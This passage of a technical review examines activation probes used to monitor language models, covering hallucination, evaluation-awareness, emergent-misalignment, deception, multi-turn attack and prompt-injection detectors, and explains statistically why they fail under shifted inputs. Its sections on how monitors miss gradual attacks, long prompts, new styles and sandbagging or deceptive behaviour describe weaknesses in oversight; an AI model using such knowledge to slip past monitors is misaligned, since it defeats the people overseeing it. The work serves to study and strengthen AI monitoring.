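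A second experiment is more convincing. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu let the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of its above-chance performance depended on how the dataset presents the answers. SAPLMA and most of the other detectors didn't have this advantage, since they were close to chance on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt.

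On HaluBench, the supervised probes DRIFT and SAPLMA both score about 0.91, clearly above word overlap at 0.77. HalluShift, which also measures change between layers but without training, scores 0.31, which means it tends to rank the answers in the wrong order. A figure in the same preprint shows word overlap scoring about 0.50 on both datasets with free-form answers.

RAGTruth is harder. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method's AUROC falls between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own table includes 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. They don't discuss the 0.78, which would be the best result on this dataset. The range from 0.43 to 0.57 is also hard to interpret because it's unclear how many answers were scored. The preprint describes a held-out test set of 20%, or 100 answers, but some of its confidence intervals are too narrow for a set that small. Chance alone would produce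 AUROCs between about 0.38 and 0.62 with 100 answers, or between 0.45 and 0.55 with all 500.

Among other inconsistencies, DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The permutation check is also weak, because it could hardly have failed. It shuffles the test labels 30 times without retraining the probe and reports only the average score, which is always close to 0.5. A fixed probe averages 0.5 on randomly shuffled labels whatever it has learned.

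### What the differences between layers add

DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce, is a probe on the trajectory across layers. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four depths, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model. For each of the six pairs of layers $a < b$, it computes

$$\phi_{ab} = \Big[\,h^{(b)} - h^{(a)},\;\; \cos\big(h^{(a)}, h^{(b)}\big),\;\; \big\|h^{(b)} - h^{(a)}\big\|\,\Big]$$

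The features for each pair of states are the full difference between them, followed by their cosine similarity and the length of the difference. In Llama-3.3-70B, each state has 8,192 numbers, so the six pairs give 49,164 features. A linear probe turns these into a probability.

To test whether the differences matter, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a version on the averaged states themselves. Over the 12 models, this simpler version had a mean AUROC of 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.669 for DRIFT and 0.706 for SAPLMA. It beat DRIFT on every model. On HaluBench, its mean was 0.883, compared with 0.879 for both DRIFT and SAPLMA.

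Some of this follows from algebra. For any weights $w$, $w^\top(h^{(b)} - h^{(a)}) = w^\top h^{(b)} - w^\top h^{(a)}$, so a linear probe on the states can reproduce any linear probe on their differences. The reverse isn't true, because the differences discard whatever the states have in common. Beyond these differences, DRIFT adds only six cosines and six lengths. The comparison is imperfect because the simpler version uses only three of the four layers, but that should have put it at a disadvantage. Damirchi and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for steps between layers over raw activations. A trajectory probe should therefore have to beat both a probe on the raw activations of the same layers and a probe on a single layer.

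### The wording of the prompt

One text-only control that doesn't need a reference answer is a classifier trained on the words of each input. Noël did this for a set of 400 prompts that researchers use to test evaluation awareness. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone gave 0.595. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests, so words such as "choices" are enough to tell them apart. A probe that separates these prompts may therefore be relying on their format, though the control doesn't prove that it is. A low AUROC wouldn't rule out other differences in the text, since a word classifier ignores word order and most of the meaning.

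Noël mainly studied the prompts that researchers use to build a probe direction. Researchers usually subtract the average activation on prompts that suggest normal use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation, but the wording of both kinds is arbitrary. Noël wrote six versions of each, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed identical task text after them. The score was the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ over all layers, so a score of 0.19 means an AUROC of 0.69 or 0.31 at the best layer.

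The next table shows scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three rows use the same evaluation wording, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment wording | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the middle of a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
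| Request to a production system | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models seem more aware of evaluations with the first wording and less aware with the last. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported a positive relationship with model size in 2025, and Archit Manek reported a negative one in 2026. Both results fall within the range of these correlations.

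Four points are few for a correlation, but chance in the choice of test prompts doesn't explain the sign changes. When Noël computed each pair's slope separately on two halves of the test prompts, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776. The sign also changed with the wording on six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2.

The directions also differ. Directions computed from different halves of the task texts with the same wording had a cosine of 0.9995, but those from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. That is far above the roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ expected for random directions, but because activations are unevenly spread, it doesn't show that the directions share a concept. More test prompts would barely help. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs about nine wordings, assuming models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

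Rewording rules out a result that depends on one choice of phrase. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that all wordings share, which is why Noël also tested a content-free direction. Manek's published direction averages the differences $a_i - b_i$ between the activations on two versions of 204 questions. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

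Shuffling within pairs keeps the questions, the model and the scoring rule but removes the consistent difference between the versions. Across four models and two prompt formats, the content-free control directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. No model beat the control by two standard deviations in both formats.

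These high control scores come partly from choosing the best layer and accepting either sign. A control score of 0.203 to 0.220 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72, about the level that Heidari and colleagues require of their probe. The models and test prompts differ, so this doesn't refute their result, but it shows why the best layer should be chosen for the control as well as for the probe. Random directions can then be harder to beat than shuffled ones. This happened on Noël's own data because the random directions varied more from layer to layer and so had more chances of a high score by luck.

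Noël's finding is about a common method of measuring a model's internal representation of being in a test. Researchers use the same method to build directions for refusal and truthfulness. Noël doesn't claim that models lack an internal representation of being in a test.

### Output entropy and other cheap signals

A language model's output already contains a measure of its uncertainty. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ as the next token, the entropy is

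$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Next-token entropy is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 nats when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Computing this baseline takes one run of the model and no access to the hidden states, so a probe that only matches it may not be worth building.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made this comparison on physics problems. They wrote 155 families of four prompts, where the prompts in each family differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They used algebra software to check that the detail can't affect the answer. They call a family sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which divides its probability by 1.65 or more. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on half of the 140 families they labelled.

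They then trained a linear probe to predict this from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They tested it on each family after training it on the others. The table shows AUROCs on 135 families.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe for correct answers | 0.766 |
| Hidden-state probe for sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Output entropy, with a trained classifier | 0.727 |
| Nine cheap measures combined, including entropy | 0.705 |
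| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Text of the model's reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe outperforms the words of the prompt by 0.11 but entropy by only 0.033. To test the smaller difference, Mishra and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 135 families and scored both predictors on each sample. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the probe and entropy are statistically indistinguishable. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because the interval also includes a substantial advantage for the probe.

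The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe uses the best of 28 layers, and its input is averaged over all four versions of a problem, which a real monitor wouldn't have. With a single version, a separately tuned probe reached 0.747. At a false positive rate of 10%, entropy also missed fewer sensitive families than the main probe (64% compared with 71%).

A probe can still be useful if it adds information to the signals that take little compute. Adding hidden states to the nine combined measures raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain, −0.001 to +0.137, just includes zero. The entropy control also can't show what the two signals have in common. It may be difficulty, since a probe trained to predict correct answers does as well as the one trained on sensitivity. After Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness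 explains, 0.738 remained, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

The result also depends on the task. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, a classifier trained on the answer's token probabilities scored 0.76 on HaluBench and 0.62 on TruthfulQA, while DRIFT scored 0.91 and 0.73. On these benchmarks, the hidden states seem to contain information that the token probabilities don't.

Mishra and colleagues also held out whole areas of physics, such as thermodynamics, and got an AUROC of 0.750. They compared this with 1,000 shuffles, which averaged 0.734, and concluded from a p-value of 0.368 that the probe may not generalise to new areas. But it is unclear from the preprint which labels they shuffled. Shuffling the sensitivity labels and retraining should give an average near 0.5, not 0.734. If they instead shuffled which family belongs to which area, the result would mean that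 holding out a real area is no harder than holding out a random group of families, which would count in the probe's favour.

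## What happens to learned probes when normal inputs change

A probe that beats every control on one dataset may fail on another whose normal inputs produce different activations. All scores may shift by the same amount, which makes the alarm threshold wrong. Each kind of input may have its own normal level, so that a normal input of one kind scores higher than an anomaly of another. Or the anomalies may no longer lie in the direction that the probe learned. A new threshold fixes a uniform shift but not the other two problems.

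### Shifted scores, uneven baselines and wrong directions

Suppose normal inputs of kind $k$ have an average activation of $\mu_k$, and anomalies of the same kind have an average of $\mu_k + \delta_k$. A linear probe with weights $w$ then gives them these average scores, leaving out the constant:

$$\text{normal: } w^\top \mu_k \qquad\qquad \text{anomalous: } w^\top \mu_k + w^\top \delta_k$$

The baseline $w^\top\mu_k$ can change while the gap $w^\top\delta_k$ between the two groups stays the same.

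The first case is a uniform shift. Before the shift, normal scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalous scores are Gaussian with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows what happens at this threshold if every score moves up or down by 1.

| Change in every score | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
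| None | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 26% | 99% | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.98 |

The AUROC doesn't change, because every anomaly still outscores the same normal inputs as before.

Now suppose that the baseline differs between kinds of input, and that these baselines are Gaussian with variance 4. If we compare an anomaly with a normal input of the same kind, the baseline cancels. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and variance $1+1=2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the two inputs are of different kinds, their baselines add to the variance, and the AUROC falls to

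$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{1+1+4+4}}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The threshold that flags 5% of all normal inputs is now 3.68, and it catches only 38% of anomalies on average. The rate varies widely by kind of input. It is 91% for a kind with a baseline of 2, but 0.4% for one with a baseline of −2.

A probe can learn a direction that is wrong for new anomalies. Suppose the training anomalies differ from normal inputs by (3, 0), so the probe learns $w = (1, 0)$. If new anomalies differ by (0, 3), the AUROC is 0.5. If they differ by (−1, 3), it is 0.24. The activations still separate the groups, but mainly along the second axis, which the probe does not use.

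Computing AUROC separately for each kind of input helps to tell these problems apart, because neither a uniform shift nor uneven baselines between kinds can lower it. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is much less informative. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on data like their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, which it attributes to superficial patterns. A shifted threshold could explain many of these losses, but it could explain the near-zero accuracies of some combinations of model and dataset only if one class dominated the test set. When a test set has equal numbers of normal and malicious prompts, a probe that ranks them correctly is at least 50% accurate at any threshold, so an accuracy near zero would require a reversed ranking.

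### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

The closest thing to a pure shift comes from *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which monitors a model for emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The monitored trajectory runs across checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, instead of layers or tokens.

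They extract a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, by comparing system prompts that express the trait with prompts that contradict it. At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts, average the last-token hidden states at one layer, and measure how far this average has moved along each direction from its value before fine-tuning. A random forest uses the seven measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers, and the alarm goes off if the prediction exceeds 6%.

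Each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had its own monitor, calibrated on four fine-tuning datasets and tested on three others. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning their actual share of misaligned answers exceeded 6%.

| Test | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Paraphrased system prompts | 0.984 | 8.8% | 2.0% |
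| All weights fine-tuned | 0.92–0.93 | 21.5–21.7% | 0–2.6% |

When GPT-4.1 reworded all 70 system prompts used to produce the directions, the ranking hardly changed, but the monitor missed 19 dangerous checkpoints instead of 4. Lowering the threshold to 5.1% reduced the share missed to 4.6%. With the original prompts and a threshold reselected for them, the monitor missed 2.3%, so the threshold explains most, but not all, of the additional misses.

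The calibration runs had used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the same monitors to models with all weights fine-tuned, the monitors missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. They attribute this to the speed of the drift, which builds up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levels off within 10 when all weights change. The AUROC also fell noticeably, so a new threshold would probably recover only part of the lost performance.

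Larger changes caused more errors. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that wasn't used for calibration, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and a linear version missed 34.5%. Refitting on that model's own fine-tuning runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and even recalibrating it didn't produce a reliable trade-off between misses and false alarms.

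### From synthetic conversations to real ones

Kulkarni's probes for detecting multi-turn attacks, which combine an activation with five drift measures, did well on synthetic conversations. But a probe trained only on those conversations flagged 99.1% of the benign chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models.

The alarm rule contributes to this figure because one flagged turn flags the whole conversation. The real conversations in the test have at least seven user turns. If turns were independent, a false alarm rate of 49% per turn would flag 99% of seven-turn conversations. Turns in the same conversation are not independent, so the actual rate per turn was probably higher, but the probe may not have flagged every turn.

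Kulkarni then trained on a combination of 1,125 synthetic conversations, 1,200 real ones and 300 from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. To test whether each source was necessary, he also left out one source at a time during training and tested on the omitted source. The table gives ranges over four models.

| Test source | All sources in training: attacks detected | Benign flagged | Source left out: attacks detected | Benign flagged |
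|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 89–96% | 0.5–2% | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| Real (LMSYS) | 52–58% | 5–7% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 99.5–100% | – | 0% | – |

SafeDialBench contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false positives. Without real conversations in training, the probes flagged every real conversation, and without SafeDialBench they flagged none of its attacks. Either result could occur because the scores shifted across the threshold or because the probe learned the wrong direction. Kulkarni also compared rankings on the real conversations for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Adding real training data improved those rankings substantially, so the threshold wasn't the only problem for that model.

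With mixed training, the probes' reported detection rate is 85–89% at a false positive rate of 2.4–4.0%, but the false positive rates for the separate sources imply 4.0–5.4% overall. The probes detected little more than half of the attacks in real conversations, well below the overall rate. An automatic moderation filter that judges single messages labelled these conversations, so some of the misses may be labelling errors.

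Mixed training also lets probes use a conversation's source as a shortcut for its label. In the training set, about 79% of the synthetic conversations, 21% of the real ones and all of the SafeDialBench ones are attacks. On the mixed test set, a detector that flagged every conversation from outside LMSYS would catch 83% of attacks at a false positive rate of 24%. The probes must use more than the source, since they flag few benign synthetic conversations. But their near-perfect detection on SafeDialBench could come from recognising the benchmark, and only a test on benign conversations in the same style could rule that out.

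Baselines also seem to vary with length among the real conversations. The detection rate fell from 53–58% in conversations of up to 10 turns to 31–42% in those with more than 20, and the false positive rate fell too. Lower scores across all long conversations would explain both drops. Kulkarni suggests that noise accumulates in long benign conversations and makes attacks less distinctive, but that alone should raise the false positive rate.

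### From one model to another

A probe trained on one model's full activations can't be applied directly to another model, because their hidden states have different sizes and the axes have no shared meaning. Drift measures are single numbers, so Kulkarni trained probes on the five measures alone and tested each probe on the other models. F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 50.4%, compared with 62.7–73.1% when training and test data came from the same model. The probe trained on Gemma 3 didn't transfer at all, while the Mistral and Llama probes transferred partly, with an F1 of 61–67%.

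Kulkarni calls an F1 score of 50.4% near random, but the chance level for F1 depends on the share of attacks. If F1 is computed per conversation, flagging every conversation would score about 70%, because 54% of the test conversations are attacks. Even the probes tested on their own model would barely beat that score.

Part of the performance loss between models may come from differences in activation scale. Nghiem and colleagues found that typical activation lengths differed by a factor of about 80 across their models, and divided each model's drift by the length of its average activation before comparing them. If drift of length 10 is large in one model and negligible in another, a probe that uses raw lengths will fail to transfer between them even if attacks have the same relative effect in both. Kulkarni's conclusion that each model needs its own probe is sensible for now, but the test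 doesn't show that the pattern of drift differs between models.

### Prompts of a million tokens

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier probe designs performed under changes in input that the researchers expected in use. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on long prompts made by surrounding a short request with large amounts of code. Most of these prompts exceeded 900,000 tokens.

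The standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes an attack. If 1,000 tokens score 10 and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 expected without the attack. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but that score rises with length even on harmless prompts. The highest of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian scores averages 3.2, and the highest of a million averages 4.9. A threshold chosen on short prompts would therefore flag many harmless long ones.

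As a compromise, the selected probe uses learned weights to compute a weighted average within each ten-token window, then keeps the highest average. The table compares it with alternatives, including an attention probe, which uses learned weights over the whole prompt.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long normal prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
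| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, using highest scores in testing | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The selected probe handles long prompts nearly as well as a probe trained on them. This shows that a probe can fail on new inputs because of how it combines its scores, even when the activations contain the information it needs. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, because activations for so many tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

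The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included them. Its false positive rate at the same threshold also varied widely with the kind of normal input: 0.7% for ordinary short coding prompts, 6.7% for harmless short questions about security, and 11.5% for harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The last figure is imprecise because it is based on only 61 conversations with 7 false alarms, counts inferred from the percentages. Uneven baselines would produce this pattern, and, unsurprisingly, questions about security score closer to attacks than ordinary programming does.

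Kramár and colleagues weight errors to suit a product in which attacks are rare. False alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. The linear probe's weighted error is only 6.2%, although it misses nearly every long attack. The selected probe's weighted error is 2.6%, comparable to 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more expensive judge. An operator with other priorities would need to look at each error rate separately.

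None of these changes involves someone trying to defeat the probe, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to it.

### Deception probes across datasets and styles

Deception probes face a different problem, because there are many ways to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using the hidden state at the last token of each answer. It used three datasets. The first contains factual questions that a system prompt tells the model to answer honestly or falsely, the second contains role-played conversations, and the third uses items from the MASK honesty benchmark in which the model contradicts its own belief. The AUROC was at least 0.98 when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, but much lower when they were tested on a different one.

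| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Role play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions | MASK | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role play | Factual questions | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role play | MASK | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Factual questions | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

A uniform shift can't cause an AUROC as low as 0.147, and uneven baselines unrelated to the label would only pull it towards 0.5. These probes use a direction that mostly ranks the two classes in the wrong order on the new data. As with Saghir's distance score, reversing the sign would help on MASK but ruin the result on the original dataset.

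Kumar tested whether the choice of layer caused the failure by retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the test dataset. The 27B model's average went from 0.602 to 0.574, so the choice of layer doesn't seem to be the cause. But the original 0.602 doesn't match the results above, which average 0.418 for the same model. The 12B model has a similar discrepancy.

The probes also depended on style. Kumar asked the models to answer like a pirate, in slang, in formal academic prose and in five other styles, then applied the probe trained on plainly worded factual answers. The average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar attributes the last figure to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

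To fix this, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

The extra training examples account for only part of the 27B probe's improvement from 0.485 to 0.983. The repaired probe uses layer 34, whereas the one that collapsed used layer 27. At layer 34, a probe without any style training already reaches 0.921 on the unseen styles, so most of the gain comes with the change of layer and only 0.062 from training on more styles. The change of layer is still part of the repair, since Kumar reselected the layer during the augmented training, but the collapse depended on the layer as well as the training data. Training on more styles raised the score on sarcastic answers from 0.793 to 0.932, while childlike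 answers scored 1.000 with or without it.

It is also unclear whether the repaired probe detects deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The original probe scored these as highly as actual lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups on the 4B and 27B models. The probe may therefore detect the instruction instead of the lie, as Kumar acknowledges. Adding styles can't separate the two, because every style includes the instruction to lie.

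### One direction or several

There are two possible explanations for why probes trained on one dataset fail on another. The training data may be too narrow, so that the probe learns accidental features of one dataset, and training on broader data would fix this. Or different kinds of deception may have so little in common that no single direction detects them all.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (ICML 2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues argue for using several directions to detect deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using simple factual statements, with a system prompt that asked the model to be honest or deceptive. They varied the wording of this prompt to target 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

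| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Probes trained directly on a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain the information, although these probes may also use superficial features of each dataset.

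Choosing the best of 16 probes after seeing the results inflates the average, so Natarajan and colleagues chose again using only half of each dataset. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so luck doesn't explain the whole gain. They also generated a test set for each type of deception. The probe designed for that type beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best probes in only 8. Six of the 16 probes gave very similar scores on the original datasets (correlations of 0.84 to 0.97). The types therefore overlap considerably, and knowing the type in advance helps less reliably than the table suggests.

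In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an executive asked whether Boeing knew about faulty software before two crashes. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe responds to whether the model departs from its role.

A single probe can detect several types of deception even if each has its own direction, but it detects each type less well than a separate probe would. Suppose ten kinds of anomaly each shift activations by 3 in a different perpendicular direction, and normal variation has variance 1 in all of them. If a probe weights the ten directions equally, each kind of anomaly shifts activations by only $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ along the probe's direction, so its AUROC is 0.75 instead of 0.98. At a false positive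 rate of 5%, it detects 24% of anomalies. Ten separate probes, with thresholds strict enough that together they flag 5% of normal inputs, detect 68%. If two kinds of anomaly shift activations in opposite directions, no probe that uses a single direction can detect both.

Kumar also rejects a single direction, partly because a probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most scored only 0.609 to 0.804 on the factual questions. But the unrestricted linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The low scores therefore show only that the direction of greatest variation isn't the most informative one. The reversed rankings between datasets are much better evidence against a single direction.

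The workshop paper *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) points towards the training procedure instead. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on two datasets about concealed insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs badly. They expressed the activations in terms of the training data's top 100 principal components, the directions along which the data varies most, then searched for a small subset that improved results on the new dataset. They used labels from the new dataset to choose the subset, but learned the probe's weights only from the role-play data.

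Between 8 and 15 directions were enough to raise the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the new data. The directions that transferred were not the ones with the largest weights in the original probe. The role-play data therefore contained a usable direction, but ordinary training had produced a different one.

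An operator wouldn't have labels for the new kind of deception, so Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting directions without them. They gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples along each direction, and it described the contrast and rated how well that contrast should generalise. A probe on the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. It beat the original probe on all three datasets with a single set of weights, so one direction can do better than the one that training finds by default. But 0.662 is poor, and the tests cover one model and one training dataset.

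How much broader data helps seems to depend on what changes. Kumar's extra styles improved results on styles not in the training data, but Kulkarni's probes failed on each source left out of training, even when trained on two others. Nghiem and colleagues' results fell in between. Their monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when they left the three harmful-advice datasets out of calibration, but 68% when they also removed a dataset about extreme sports, the last remaining one that had made all four models misaligned. The monitor seems to need some dangerous examples in calibration, but not necessarily ones similar to those it must later detect.

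No one has directly tested either explanation for deception. Natarajan and colleagues compared only probes trained on simple factual statements, so their results don't show how a probe trained on nine of their datasets would perform on the tenth. If it scored close to the 0.993 of a probe trained on that tenth dataset, narrow training data would be the better explanation. If it stayed near 0.7 however many datasets they added, the case for separate probes would be much stronger.

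## Baselines for each input and alarm thresholds

Differences in baseline between kinds of input are not a problem if each anomaly is compared with a normal input of the same kind, because their shared baseline cancels. Operators rarely have a matching normal input for each input, but they can sometimes record the model's state twice on the same input, before and after the part that might contain an attack, and subtract one reading from the other.

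### Activation deltas

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this idea to detect prompt injections. They first give the model only the user's task, such as a question, and record the last token's activation at one layer. They then give it the task together with the outside text and record the activation again. Both prompts end with a sentence asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, so that the last token reflects the instructions. The "activation delta" is the difference:

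$$\Delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

A linear probe then classifies this difference as clean or injected.

The training texts were paragraphs from a question-answering dataset, some with an added instruction, such as a trivia question. Only the test texts contained jailbreaks or malicious requests. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.83 at layer 0 and at least 0.994 at the best layer tested.

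One control tests whether the probe reacts to any question in the text. On the smallest model, Phi-3 3.8B, the injected texts contained a request such as "please answer", while the clean texts mentioned the same question in passing and answered it. The AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7 but 0.997 at layer 23. The probe can therefore distinguish a request from a mention at later layers, although the stock phrase that introduced each injection may have helped.

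These models date from 2023 and 2024. On a private collection with longer documents, other languages and subtler injections, the probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 with it. *Get my drift?* appeared at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in April 2025.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, based on a public contest. The 839 participants wrote emails to trick a simulated assistant into sending a message, and they knew which defences they faced. The organisers later replayed the 29,011 attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. At the thresholds the organisers used, no detector flagged any of their synthetic harmless emails. The table shows the share of attacks detected, where TaskTracker is the activation-delta detector.

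| Detector | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 14B | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 14B | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

These are good results against human attackers, but synthetic emails are a lenient test of false alarms, since real mail is full of instructions from one person to another. The contest also shares authors with the original work. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025), an outside evaluation, reports an accuracy of only about 71% for TaskTracker when the injected instruction closely resembled the user's own, and over 99% for the competing detector it presents. A badly placed threshold could explain part of the gap, but an injection that resembles the user's task may also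 change the model's state very little.

### When subtraction helps

Suppose each reading is a single number with variance $\sigma^2$, and the two readings have correlation $r$ across normal inputs. The variance of their difference is

$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2(1-r)\,\sigma^2$$

Subtraction therefore reduces the noise only if $r$ exceeds 0.5. At $r = 0.9$ the variance falls to a fifth of the original, but at $r = 0.2$ it rises to 1.6 times the original. The correlation is high if most normal variation comes from something both readings share, such as the language of the user's request. A long document on a new subject tends to lower the correlation.

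We can also subtract only a fraction $b$ of the first reading. The variance is then $(1 + b^2 - 2br)\sigma^2$. It is lowest at $b = r$, where it equals $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$, which is never more than the original variance. A linear probe that receives both readings can learn such a fraction, so plain subtraction is most useful when $r$ is high or training data are scarce.

Subtraction also removes any anomaly that the first reading already contains. If an attack shifts the second reading by $\delta$ and the first by $c\delta$, only $(1-c)\delta$ remains. Relative to the standard deviation of the noise, the signal changes by a factor of

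$$\frac{1-c}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the factor is 2.24 if the first reading is clean, but 0.89 if it already contains 60% of the shift. Abdelnabi and colleagues assume that the user's task is trustworthy, so their first reading should be clean. But a jailbreak in the user's own message would affect both readings. Gradual attacks are also a problem. If an attack shifts the activation by 3 in six equal steps, it adds only 0.5 to the difference between neighbouring turns.

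### Matched control conversations

The baseline can also come from a different text. Kulkarni proposed subtracting the drift of a harmless conversation on the same topic, but didn't test it.

In the earlier example of uneven baselines, the baselines had variance 4 between kinds of input, scores had variance 1 within each kind, and attacks raised the score by 3. If each topic is one kind, the scores of two harmless conversations on the same topic have a correlation of $4/5 = 0.8$. Subtracting the score of one control on the same topic would remove the baseline but add the control's own noise, so the variance would fall from 5 to 2. Averaging several controls would reduce the added noise.

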